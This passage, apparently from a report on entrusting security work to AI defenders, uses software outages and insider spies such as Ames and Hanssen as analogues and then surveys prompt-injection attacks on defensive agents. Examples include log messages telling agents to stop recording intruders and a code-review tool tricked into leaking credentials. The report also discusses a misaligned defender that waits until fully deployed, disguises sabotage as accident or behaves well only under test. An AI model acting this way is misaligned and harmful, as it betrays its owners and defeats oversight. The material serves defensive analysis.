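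These relays mostly worked as engineers had set them, so they were not hidden failures in the strict sense. The settings were wrong for a badly strained grid, and years of normal operation had done little to reveal this. CrowdStrike's wildcards hid its missing value in much the same way.

### Faults, takeovers and the software's own aims

The CrowdStrike outage and the 2003 blackout were reliability failures, in which software and relays did something nobody intended because people had made mistakes in designing or testing them. SolarWinds and Kaseya were compromises, in which outsiders turned a product against its users. Misalignment, in which the software's own aims cause the failure, is a third kind, and none of these products had aims. These incidents therefore can't be used to estimate p in the earlier inequality, the probability that an AI defender is misaligned.

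These incidents are much better evidence about H. A hospital can't use a computer that won't start, whether a programmer made a counting error, a criminal broke in or an AI sabotaged it. The damage depends mainly on the software's permissions and reach.

Faults and takeovers also use up part of the gain that would justify accepting some risk of misalignment. Let E be their expected cost. The condition for handing over a job becomes

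p < (B − M − E) / H

In the original example, the gain was $1 million and the acceptable chance of misalignment was 1 in 100. Suppose the defender also has a 0.3% chance of a disastrous fault and a 0.3% chance of being taken over by an attacker, and either would cost $100 million, as misalignment would. E is then $600,000, and the acceptable chance of misalignment falls to 1 in 250. If each chance rose to 0.5%, E would equal the whole gain, and even a perfectly aligned system would not be worth using.

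A privileged job therefore needs assurance against all three causes, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging another. Thorough crash testing does not reveal an AI's motives. Customers can check a digital signature to confirm that an update came from its maker, but updates from a hostile AI working for the maker would also be correctly signed. Even good evidence of alignment applies only to the model that people tested, so it is no help if an attacker has since replaced or altered that model.

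Sabotage can also be hard to tell from an accident afterwards. If an AI system had written CrowdStrike's rules and wanted to stop 8.5 million computers, it could have used the same mismatch between 20 values and 21 fields. Investigators would have found the same gap in the tests and might reasonably have called it an accident. A company that lets an AI defender write its own updates should therefore keep records of how the AI produced them, and treat a serious fault as possible evidence about the AI's motives.

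### Staged updates

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It now requires tests of every field without wildcards, and tests every new rule before release. Each rule goes first to a small group of machines, then to successively larger groups, with a wait after each stage to check for problems. Customers can choose when and where to install the rules. Microsoft has urged other security companies to adopt similar practices, according to SecurityWeek.

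Releasing a security rule in stages delays protection, but the delay can be cheap. Suppose a company protects a million computers. A new attack infects one in 10,000 unprotected computers a day and each infection costs $10,000, so the average cost is $1 per unprotected computer per day. A faulty rule would cost $500 for each computer it crashed.

If the company sends a new rule to 1% of the computers and waits a day before sending it to the rest, the delay costs about $990,000. If the rule is faulty, stopping it at the first stage saves $495 million. The wait is therefore worthwhile if more than one rule in 500 is faulty. An hour's wait costs only about $41,000, so it is worthwhile even if only one rule in 12,000 is faulty. An hour would usually be enough to reveal a crash like the one in July 2024.

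A staged rollout would probably not reveal a misaligned defender, which could behave well at every stage and cause harm only when it was running everywhere. The SolarWinds backdoor similarly stayed inactive for two weeks, and a patient AI could wait much longer. If every copy responded to the same public event, as Buhl and colleagues fear, each stage would look safe until the day they all acted. Staging would still catch a hostile system that was impatient or careless. The company could also help by keeping some machines on an older version for months, although that version might be misaligned too.

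After it was attacked, SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results. An intruder would have to tamper with all three in the same way to escape notice. This is a good defence against compromise, but it doesn't protect against a malicious author. If a hostile AI put a backdoor in the source code, all three environments would build it and the results would match.

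### Moving security software out of the kernel

Microsoft has also tried to limit the damage that faulty security software can do to Windows. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel, as ordinary programs do. If a security product crashes, the computer should then keep running. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* reported that the system was an early version and optional for security companies.

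By November 2025, Microsoft was moving antivirus enforcement out of the kernel and setting stricter requirements for the drivers that remained, according to Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025). Microsoft expected the amount of kernel code to keep shrinking, so the change was not complete as 2026 began. CrowdStrike had warned in 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could do without a kernel driver.

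A misaligned defender running outside the kernel would find it harder to hide from Windows or interfere with its inner workings. But a security product still has to be able to stop programs, quarantine files and disconnect computers from the network. Neither the SolarWinds nor the Kaseya attack depended on a product running in the kernel. Kaseya's VSA could install software on clients' computers with the highest ordinary level of permission, which was enough to encrypt their files. Tarnbrook's defender could likewise disable every administrator's account without running code in the kernel.

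BetaNews' *Windows Resiliency Initiative* reports that Windows 11 has also gained Quick Machine Recovery, which lets a computer download a repair from Microsoft if it repeatedly fails to start. This makes crashes easier to reverse whatever their cause, so it would reduce the harm from crude sabotage as well as from faults. It would not help if a defender had copied patients' results or destroyed backups.

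The changes to power grids suggest a limit that works better against misalignment. North American regulators now require utilities to set relays on major lines to tolerate at least 150% of the line's rated current, even when the voltage has sagged. A relay can't change its own settings, so the limit would hold whatever caused the relay to malfunction. Tarnbrook could similarly program its network equipment to let the defender disconnect at most 20 computers an hour without approval. That would be enough to stop the fast attack described earlier, in which prompt action limited the loss to three or four computers. A faulty or hostile defender could disconnect only 1% of the computers in the first hour, provided it couldn't change the network equipment's settings. It could still copy data or fail to report an intruder. The limit would also slow a working defender. If an attack had already reached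 200 computers, the defender would have to wait for a person's approval before it could isolate most of them.

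## Security and counterintelligence staff who turned against their employers

Unlike CrowdStrike's and SolarWinds's products, human defenders have aims of their own and can turn on the people they protect. Governments and companies have long given guards, auditors and counterintelligence officers access that they deny to most other staff, and some of the worst betrayals on record came from those people.

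### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames worked for the CIA for 31 years. In September 1983 he became head of a counterintelligence branch that protected the agency's Soviet operations. He had to judge whether the CIA's Soviet sources were genuine and whether the KGB had discovered them. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he could see every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide in this post.

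In April 1985, worried about debts, Ames offered the KGB information for $50,000. In June he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the best CIA and FBI sources. He later admitted doing this partly to protect himself, because some of those sources were well placed to tell the CIA about him. In most other jobs, he wouldn't have known which sources threatened him.

His work also gave him innocent explanations for suspicious behaviour. The CIA had approved his lunches with a Soviet diplomat, whom he was supposedly assessing as a possible recruit, and he used them to pass on secrets and collect cash. During a lie-detector test in 1986, he reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that his job involved recruiting Soviets and that they might approach him on his next posting, and the examiner passed him.

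The FBI arrested Ames in February 1994, almost nine years after he began spying. He had betrayed more than a hundred Soviet and East European cases. The CIA lost virtually all its sources on the Soviet Union, and ten of them were executed.

Ames's post was only part of the reason he went undetected. He drank heavily and paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000. He carried documents out of the building in bags, which the CIA had stopped searching because staff found the searches inconvenient. A colleague reported his sudden wealth in 1989, but the investigator soon left for a two-month training course and nobody took over the case. An agency that enforced its ordinary rules might have caught him years earlier.

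### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began spying for the Soviet Union in 1979, eight months after he moved to a counterintelligence squad. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2003) describes three periods of spying, totaling about nine years, between 1979 and his arrest in 2001.

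Hanssen worked twice in the FBI unit that analysed Soviet intelligence, where he could see the bureau's most sensitive sources and technical operations. He told investigators that this access had made the second job "overwhelmingly attractive" to him.

He could also monitor the search for him. He broke off contact with the KGB in December 1991, when he knew the FBI and CIA were starting a new hunt for a traitor. Later he searched the FBI's case files for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. In 1999 he came across the investigation into his own spying and learned that the FBI was pursuing a CIA officer, whom it later cleared.

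Hanssen once broke into his colleagues' computers, then grew nervous and reported the break-in himself. He said he had done it to demonstrate poor security, and nobody questioned his explanation.

Hanssen gave away American plans for nuclear war and the identities of dozens of sources, at least three of whom were executed. Ames had already betrayed two of the three, so adding the deaths from both cases would probably count some people twice.

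Hanssen had some of his access because of careless security. He read files on Soviet spying in an unmonitored room while he still worked on criminal cases, and he did most of his later searching from a quiet liaison job at the State Department. The inspector general concluded that he escaped detection because of the FBI's poor security rather than because he was especially clever. His case is therefore partly a warning against giving anyone such broad access.

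### Kim Philby

MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, put Kim Philby in charge of a case that could have exposed him as a Soviet agent. Soviet intelligence had recruited him in the 1930s, before he joined MI6, and by 1945 he ran MI6's section for countering Soviet spies. That year Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet official in Istanbul, offered to identify Soviet agents in Britain, apparently including one who headed a counterintelligence section in London. MI6 gave the case to Philby, who warned Moscow and took his time travelling to Istanbul. Soviet officials removed Volkov before he could talk. Philby fled to Moscow in 1963.

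### Ransomware responders who joined the attackers

Ransomware criminals scramble a company's files and demand money to restore them. Some victims hire a specialist to negotiate. Angelo Martino did this work for the company DigitalMint, according to The Hacker News' *Ransomware Negotiator Gets 70 Months in Prison for Aiding BlackCat Attacks* (2026).

From April 2023, Martino represented five victims of the criminal group BlackCat in ransom negotiations while secretly working for the group. According to the Department of Justice's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*, he told BlackCat how much the victims' insurance would cover and what their internal negotiating positions were, and BlackCat paid him for this. He needed only the information his clients had given him in confidence, not access to their computers.

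Martino also attacked other companies with Kevin Martin, a colleague, and Ryan Goldberg, an incident response manager at another security company. They used BlackCat's software and agreed to give its administrators 20% of any ransom.

All three men pleaded guilty. A federal judge sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years each (Department of Justice, *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, April 2026). Martino received 70 months in July (Department of Justice, *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*). By then, investigators had seized $10 million of his assets, and the court had set a hearing for 17 September on how much he must repay.

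The case allows a rough comparison between betraying clients and attacking strangers. Holt (2026), in *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced*, reports that the five clients paid more than $75 million in total. The three men attacked five companies themselves and received one payment, of $1.2 million.

BlackCat was already extorting Martino's clients, so he didn't cause the whole $75 million. Jacobs, in *This ransomware negotiator was paid to fight hackers*, says only that some of the payments were probably higher because of the leaks. But if the leaks raised the total by more than about 1.6%, they cost victims more in ransom than the men's own attacks did. This comparison leaves out other harm, such as the leak of patient records from a doctor's office the men attacked.

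### Whether protectors betray more often or do more damage

These cases might suggest that protectors betray their employers more often than other staff do (a claim about p in the earlier inequality) or do more damage when they betray them (a claim about H).

Famous cases are poor evidence about p, because people remember the most harmful ones. Suppose an agency has 1,000 protectors and 100,000 other staff, and one person in 1,000 in each group turns traitor. Suppose also that every traitor among the protectors becomes famous, but only one in a hundred of the others does. Protectors would then make up half of the famous traitors, even though they were no more likely to turn.

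| | Protectors | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| People employed | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Traitors | 1 | 100 |
| Famous traitors | 1 | 1 |

Half the famous traitors are protectors, even though protectors are only 1% of the staff and no less loyal than anyone else.

Fuller lists of spies avoid some of this bias. PERSEREC, a research centre in the US Defense Department, has studied American spies for decades. Katherine Herbig's PERSEREC report, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 people, or about three a year, and describes the kinds of work they did. More than four million Americans held security clearances in 2015, so known spies are very rare. But calculating a rate for protectors also requires the number of loyal people in the same jobs, and agencies generally keep the size of their counterintelligence staff secret. The list also leaves out spies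 who were never caught, and protectors may be better than most at avoiding detection.

By August 1991, the Ames investigation had identified 198 CIA employees with access to the betrayed cases. Ames was one of them, which gives a rate of about 0.5%. But investigators drew up the list because they already suspected that someone on it was a spy, so the rate can't show how common spies are among people with such access.

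Security and counterintelligence staff may betray their employers at a higher rate than other staff, because protective posts appeal to people who want to do so. Hanssen arranged his own transfer to counterintelligence, and Ames asked several times for more sensitive Soviet work. But loyal officers also ask for interesting postings, so these cases don't prove that the rate is higher.

There is better evidence that traitors in counterintelligence do more damage. In 1988 the CIA counted 16 recruited sources that it had lost in 1985 and 1986. Ames and Edward Lee Howard had both gone to the KGB by then. The CIA had dismissed Howard in 1983 while training him for a posting in Moscow. He certainly knew about three of the 16 sources and might have known about seven more, but he couldn't have known about the other six. Although both men betrayed the CIA at about the same time, Ames, who worked in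 counterintelligence, had far more information to sell.

This comparison covers only two people, and Howard was a trainee. A senior officer who ran Soviet operations might have known as much as Ames without having a protective job. The comparison therefore supports the view that wide access makes betrayal worse, and that protective posts matter because they often come with such access.

The greater harm protectors can do by turning against their employers raises the alignment requirement, because it lowers the acceptable probability of betrayal even if protectors are as loyal as everyone else.

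### What the agencies changed

Neither investigation concluded that a protective purpose justified easier vetting. The inspector general found that the FBI's security had relied on trust. In 25 years, the bureau never gave Hanssen a lie-detector test or asked him to disclose his finances, and it reviewed his background only once. One of the report's 21 recommendations was that the FBI consider more frequent and thorough checks on employees with unusually broad access.

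Other recommendations aimed to stop security staff from investigating themselves. The inspector general wanted a permanent unit whose only task would be to look for spies inside the FBI. Senior officers from the CIA and other agencies would rotate through a post in the FBI's counterespionage section, and employees who might be suspects in a case would have to step aside from it. The FBI would also check whether staff were searching its computers to find out if they were under investigation. CBS News' *FBI's Internal Security Lacking* reports that the FBI agreed to the separate unit only in 2007, after several years of argument.

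The CIA had similar trouble looking for a traitor among its own staff, and for years it didn't formally tell FBI headquarters that it suspected Ames. After his case, Congress passed a law requiring agencies to tell the FBI immediately when they have signs that secrets may have reached a foreign power. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Oversight Over Intelligence Activities* (1995) describes the law as the most significant counterintelligence legislation Congress had ever passed.

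Some institutions also use a two-person rule, under which nobody can take a dangerous step alone. The US military has long applied one to nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency announced one for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had done that job, copied many secret files.

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem or that insiders will never conspire. They deliberately chose bad failures, so their cases can't show how common betrayal is, but they do show how precautions fail. A second guard, for instance, gives no protection if he shares the first one's aim, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her together in 1984.

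Rotating staff between posts makes a long-running scheme harder to hide, but it can also give a disloyal employee access to new information, as each of Ames's moves did. His managers sent him to the Counterintelligence Center in 1990 partly because they no longer wanted him in the Soviet division, and there he could see data on nearly every double agent the United States controlled.

Stricter vetting also harms innocent people. After Ames's arrest, FBI managers proposed random lie-detector tests, but their superiors refused, mainly because they feared false accusations. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test that catches eight of the ten. Even on fairly generous assumptions about the test's accuracy, nearly 1,600 loyal employees would also fail it.

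### How an AI defender differs from a human one

The most obvious difference between these people and an AI system is motive. Ames had debts and said the KGB's later promise of $2 million sealed his cooperation. Martino bought a fishing boat. An AI system has no debts and no missed promotion to resent, so some common reasons for betrayal may not apply to it. If it turns against its overseers, it will probably be because training gave it aims they didn't intend, or because an attacker has altered or misled it.

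When a traitor isn't paid, investigators lose one of their best clues. They identified Ames by matching his bank deposits to his lunches with a Soviet diplomat. Hanssen said that he would never have spied if he had thought he was likely to be caught, and that a serious system of financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other measure. Nobody can imprison an AI, and while the threat of retraining might deter a system that wants to keep its aims, it would also give that system a reason to hide them.

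Vetting officers also examine a person's past by interviewing neighbours and former colleagues and looking for debts, lies and divided loyalties. An AI has no life outside its work to examine. Its developers have its training data and earlier versions, which in some ways are a fuller record than any biography, but nobody can reliably predict from them what the system will do when it has a chance to cause harm.

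This may be less of a loss than it seems, because agencies made poor use of the life histories they had. Hanssen was married with six children, attended mass every day and spoke strongly against communism. Ames's managers ignored the many warnings in his history.

An AI defender's clearest advantage over human staff is that it can be tested more thoroughly. The CIA gave Ames two lie-detector tests while he was spying. Tarnbrook could put its defender in the same tempting situation ten thousand times, changing one detail at a time and erasing its memory after each attempt. Researchers can also examine some of what happens inside a model. Neither method is dependable yet, as the UK auditors found when they tried to identify sandbagging models. A system that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends.

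In his second polygraph test, in 1991, Ames showed signs of deception when asked about hidden contacts with foreigners. The CIA called the test incomplete and retested him four days later with a different examiner, and he passed. Investigators then became less suspicious of him. A company that retrains and retests an AI until it passes could likewise be reassured without knowing whether the retraining had changed the system's aims or only its answers.

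The largest difference between human staff and copies of a model is that the copies share one disposition. Suppose an agency employs 198 people and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being a traitor. There is about a 63% chance that it has at least one, but nearly all the others will be loyal. Ames's colleagues, for example, reported his spending and kept the investigation going. If the agency instead uses 198 copies of one model, and the model has a 0.5% chance of being hostile, there is a 99.5% chance that it has no traitors. Otherwise all 198 copies are hostile, so none will report the others.

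A two-person rule that pairs two copies of the same model may provide very little protection against misalignment. Tarnbrook would do better to pair its defender with a person or a different model, although models from different companies also tend to make some of the same mistakes.

The separation between protectors and investigators carries over more easily. Tarnbrook's defender reads the company's logs, so it could discover an investigation of itself much as Hanssen did. If engineers suspect that it has been hiding alerts, they should keep their notes and test results on systems it can't read. They also shouldn't ask the defender, or another copy of it, to investigate, for the same reason that MI6 shouldn't have sent Philby to Istanbul.

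## How attackers manipulate defensive AI

Ames and Hanssen volunteered to work for Soviet intelligence, but an outsider can also manipulate an AI defender that would not betray anyone on its own, because the defender's job is to read what attackers write. It opens suspicious files and emails, examines strangers' code, and searches logs that record what intruders typed.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. If someone hides an order in the material, the model may follow it as though its owner had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker who wants to use it against an office assistant first has to get the text in front of the assistant. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that this step takes no extra effort when the AI reads security logs. Tarnbrook's servers record every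 attempt to break in, so the intruder's words automatically reach the defender along with the evidence of the attack.

### Four aims

An attacker may want a defensive AI to miss an attack, act against its owner, learn something false, or do damage by overreacting to something harmless.

In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a French news report from October 2026, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point described a firm whose AI agents read its security logs. Intruders left a message in their web traffic telling the agents to stop recording them for ten minutes. The agents obeyed, and a last message told the agents to go back to normal. Nobody noticed the attack. The story is second-hand, and Check Point sells protection against such attacks.

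Pandey and Bhujang measured the same weakness in GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. They gave it artificial attack logs, each with an added message to the model. Blunt orders to ignore its instructions never made it label an attack harmless, but messages that claimed to come from the security team succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no special protection. When the model summarised logs, one kind of message made it leave out or play down the attack in 96% of its summaries. These summaries almost never used the word "benign", so a monitor that looked for that word would have missed almost all of them. The strongest of three simple defences cut the messages' average success rate across all tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%.

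Attackers could mislead defences based on machine learning even before those defences could process language. In 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber tested a Cylance antivirus product that used machine learning to detect dangerous files. The product was strongly inclined to classify files as safe if they resembled a certain video game. When the researchers added text from the game to 384 malicious files, the product accepted nearly 90% of them, though they were just as harmful as before. Cylance said this was not a universal bypass, and changed the product.

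Attackers can make a defensive tool act against its owner. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code changes for vulnerabilities. A researcher submitted a change containing hidden instructions, and the tool posted secret credentials in a public comment. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid rewards for reports of such flaws in their agents but said little about the flaws publicly.

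Corrupting what a defender learns takes longer, but the effect can last. A Google researcher reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by marking spam as legitimate. AI agents that keep notes between tasks give attackers another route. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, who warns that an agent may recall a planted falsehood weeks later. He says that so far mainly researchers have demonstrated this. At Tarnbrook, a false note describing a nightly transfer of patients' results as a routine backup could hide a theft for months. Christiano's argument about low stakes is also weaker here, because it relies on retraining to correct mistakes, and the attacker influences the training.

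One example of a provoked response came in 2013, when Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer software on many customers' computers. The head of Microsoft's antimalware research later told Reuters that someone had put malicious code into a copy of the legitimate file, which led the program to treat the original as dangerous too. An attacker who couldn't reach Tarnbrook's blood analysers might similarly make them look infected so that the defender disconnects them. This is easier if the company has told the defender to prefer false alarms to missed attacks. A cap on how many machines the defender can disconnect would limit the damage.

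### The Friendly Fire study

AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) presents a study called "Friendly Fire", in which Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf attacked AI agents that were doing defensive work. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can read, write and run code. IT Pro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5. Both agents ran with their normal settings, in a mode that lets them run commands they classify as safe without human approval.

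The researchers asked the agents to check the security of a software library written by a stranger, a task the agents' developers recommend. Misleading text in the library led the agents to run malicious code on the user's computer. A real attacker could have used this to take control of the machine. A user who had rejected the library without asking for the check would have been safer. AI Now's summary gives no success rate, so the result shows that such an attack can work but not how often.

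The AI Now Institute concludes that AI agents are unfit for safety-critical and national security work, and that developers can't solve the problem by improving the models. It advises against letting an agent read untrusted material if the agent can also run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, or if its output informs security decisions. It doesn't think human approval is enough, because people who are busy or used to trusting the agent may approve whatever it proposes. It wants governments to reconsider using these agents for cyber defence. Taken literally, the advice would rule out even an agent that only summarised Tarnbrook's logs, since engineers would act on the summaries.

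Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that Khlaaf and Milanov told both developers about the attack and offered to help verify it, even though it fell outside the companies' policies for reporting flaws. Neither company had replied when IT Pro published its article. In August, Anthropic made the self-approving mode the default on most Claude Code plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying, "we’ve pretty much mitigated every attack". Less than three weeks later, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described a new attack on the same mode. Johann Rehberger, the independent researcher who found it, claimed that it worked 80% of the time. In a few cases, the mode's own safety check kept the agent from stopping the harmful code. An intruder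 needs only one attack that works, even though Rehberger's figure is for a single attack of his own design and isn't a rate for attacks in general.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts that the weakness is real but rejects AI Now's conclusion about defence. In Infosecurity Magazine, he blames a set-up in which one agent reads untrusted material, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, restrained only by an automatic safety check. Tarnbrook could instead have one agent examine the library on a sealed machine that holds no passwords, then wipe the machine. Malicious code would then have little to attack. This is much better at stopping an agent from acting against its owner than from missing something, because the sealed agent could still report that a dangerous library was safe.

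### How well models resist

In 2025, most models resisted manipulation poorly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a large public competition, found attack success rates near 100% across many models and situations. By the end of that year, the best models resisted single attempts better, but repeated attempts still often succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of very strong attacks in which a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6%, and a hundred attempts 63%.

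*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public competition. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack normally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

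The attackers had advantages that a stranger usually lacks. They could see the agent's conversation, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could try as often as they liked. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single exchange with the agent, but the competition did not test longer attacks that adapt to the agent's replies. The rates per attempt also include clumsy attempts. When the researchers tried the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on the other models, between 44% and 81% worked.

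Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, quotes newer benchmark figures for Claude Opus 5 and its rivals in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The benchmark, by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
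| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20%. Some situations were probably easy to exploit, while others held up however often the attacker tried. The average doesn't show which situations were easy to exploit, and the owner of a defensive AI would want to know that.

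An attacker's chance of success also depends heavily on the kind of work the AI is doing. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded one time in six, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had got through 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Safeguards helped a later model, Opus 4.8, much more in a web browser, where VentureBeat reports that they cut the success rate from 31.5% to 0.5% in Anthropic's tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. These are a developer's tests of its own products, and none of them used a security job like Tarnbrook's, where nearly everything suspicious the agent reads may come from an opponent.

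Training against more attacks doesn't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. They then tried new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. The copy trained on more attacks failed on up to 19 tasks, and the other on up to 11. The larger collection seems to have been mostly the same few tricks in different words. The pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the team tried, all with small models.

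The team also built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of trick and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Standard attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who rewrote their messages over about 250 tries still got through on up to 10% of the weak spots. The trained agent also completed slightly more of its ordinary work than before.

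A filter that discards anything suspicious is a poor alternative for a defender. An agent under attack finished only about 16% of the user's real tasks with one such filter, PromptGuard, because the filter threw out data the agent needed. If Tarnbrook's defender filtered its logs this way, an intruder could get evidence of a break-in discarded by making it look like a prompt injection. It would be better to keep the suspicious log entry and raise an alarm, since a hidden message to the defender is itself good evidence of an attack.

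### Security flaw or misalignment

A defensive AI can serve Tarnbrook faithfully for a year and then help the first intruder who writes to it in the right way. Tests with honest inputs would have missed this weakness. An AI whose job involves hostile input therefore needs aims that hold when someone tries to change them, and overseers need evidence from tests in which skilled people have tried.

Many security specialists would say that such manipulation has nothing to do with alignment. A nurse who follows a forged doctor's order has made a mistake, but nobody would call her disloyal. OpenAI calls prompt injection a "frontier security challenge", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Irregular distinguishes agents that an outsider exploits from agents that are themselves the threat. Mahammadli goes further and says that the problem comes from how these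 systems handle language, so training can't remove it.

Training clearly reduces a model's vulnerability to prompt injection, though it may not remove it. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a hard science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The researchers think developers' training methods explain more of these differences than ability does. Schneier argues that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

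Some developers also treat good aims as part of the protection. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic listing "strong model alignment" as one of several layers that together bring the success rate of attacks close to zero. Checking before every action whether it serves the user is very close to what alignment means.

Whether a failure counts as misalignment depends on what happened inside the agent. If the agent ran malicious code because it mistook the code for a harmless test, it was still trying to help its owner. If it gave up its owner's aim for the attacker's, it was misaligned for that moment, whatever caused the change. Mahammadli says that more advanced models in the Friendly Fire study sometimes noticed an inconsistency and ran the code anyway, which is hard to excuse as an honest mistake.

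For the decision to hand over a job, the main consequence is where the risk goes in the inequality. If hijacking is a security flaw, it belongs in E, the expected cost of faults and takeovers, and not in p:

p < (B − M − E) / H

Suppose Tarnbrook's defender is worth $1 million a year and could do $90 million of harm, M is close to zero, and a serious attacker tries to hijack the defender once every four years. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, E is $450,000 a year, and Tarnbrook can accept a 1 in 164 chance that the defender is hostile. If the chance of success is 20%, E is $4.5 million a year, so the defender isn't worth using even if its aims are perfect. The 2% and 20% match two rates in the table, but they are only illustrations, since a benchmark can't predict how a real attacker would fare against Tarnbrook.

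People who count hijacking as misalignment would add it to p instead, and would make much the same decision about the job. The label has more effect on what evidence they look for. A company that treats hijacking as a security problem might accept a defender because it passed its alignment tests, and leave attacks to a separate team that never tests the model. A company that treats it as an alignment problem might trust training too much and neglect limits on access. Those limits help in both cases. If Tarnbrook cut the harm its defender could do to $5 million, even the attacker with a 20% chance would cost it only $250,000 a year, and it could accept about a 1 in 7 chance that the defender was hostile.

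After a defensive AI fails, engineers can run the same task again without the attacker's text. If the AI now behaves well, the text was probably the cause, and they should look for ways to keep such text from influencing it. If it misbehaves again, something else is at fault. However, a hostile AI that recognised the second run as a test could behave well during it, leading engineers to blame the attacker's text by mistake.

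### Offensive tools and chosen targets

An AI that writes exploits in a sealed laboratory reads what the researchers give it, and they can choose material that no opponent has touched. Outside a laboratory, the people who run an offensive tool still pick the target and the moment, and the target usually doesn't know that an AI is coming. Tarnbrook's defensive AI has to read messages from anyone on the internet at any hour. Suppose each hostile message has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of manipulating either system. An offensive tool that reads ten such messages a year would have about a 0.1% chance of being manipulated that year, compared with about 63% for a defensive AI that reads 10,000.

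Some targets do try to manipulate the AI attacking them. Security teams set up decoy computers to attract intruders and can fill these with text meant for an AI. Researchers have shown that a malicious server can hijack an AI penetration tester and gain access to the tester's machine. An AI that studies open-source code to write exploits could also encounter the kind of text that Milanov and Khlaaf used, although an AI confined to a sealed laboratory could do little harm to anyone outside.

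Some defensive jobs involve very little hostile input. An AI that rewrites the hospital's old software in a memory-safe language mainly reads the hospital's own code. Its exposure is low as long as the hospital knows who wrote that code, but much hospital software includes open-source components, and a contributor could plant malicious code in one of them, as Jia Tan did in XZ Utils.

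## Judgments about what counts as a threat

A defensive AI has to decide what to treat as a threat even if nobody manipulates it. Suppose Tarnbrook's defender sees a technician's account copying thousands of test results late at night. An intruder may have stolen her password, or she may be collecting evidence that the company sent hospitals results it knew were faulty. The logs look the same either way. An instruction to protect Tarnbrook doesn't settle whether she is a threat, and locking her account might protect the company but harm patients.

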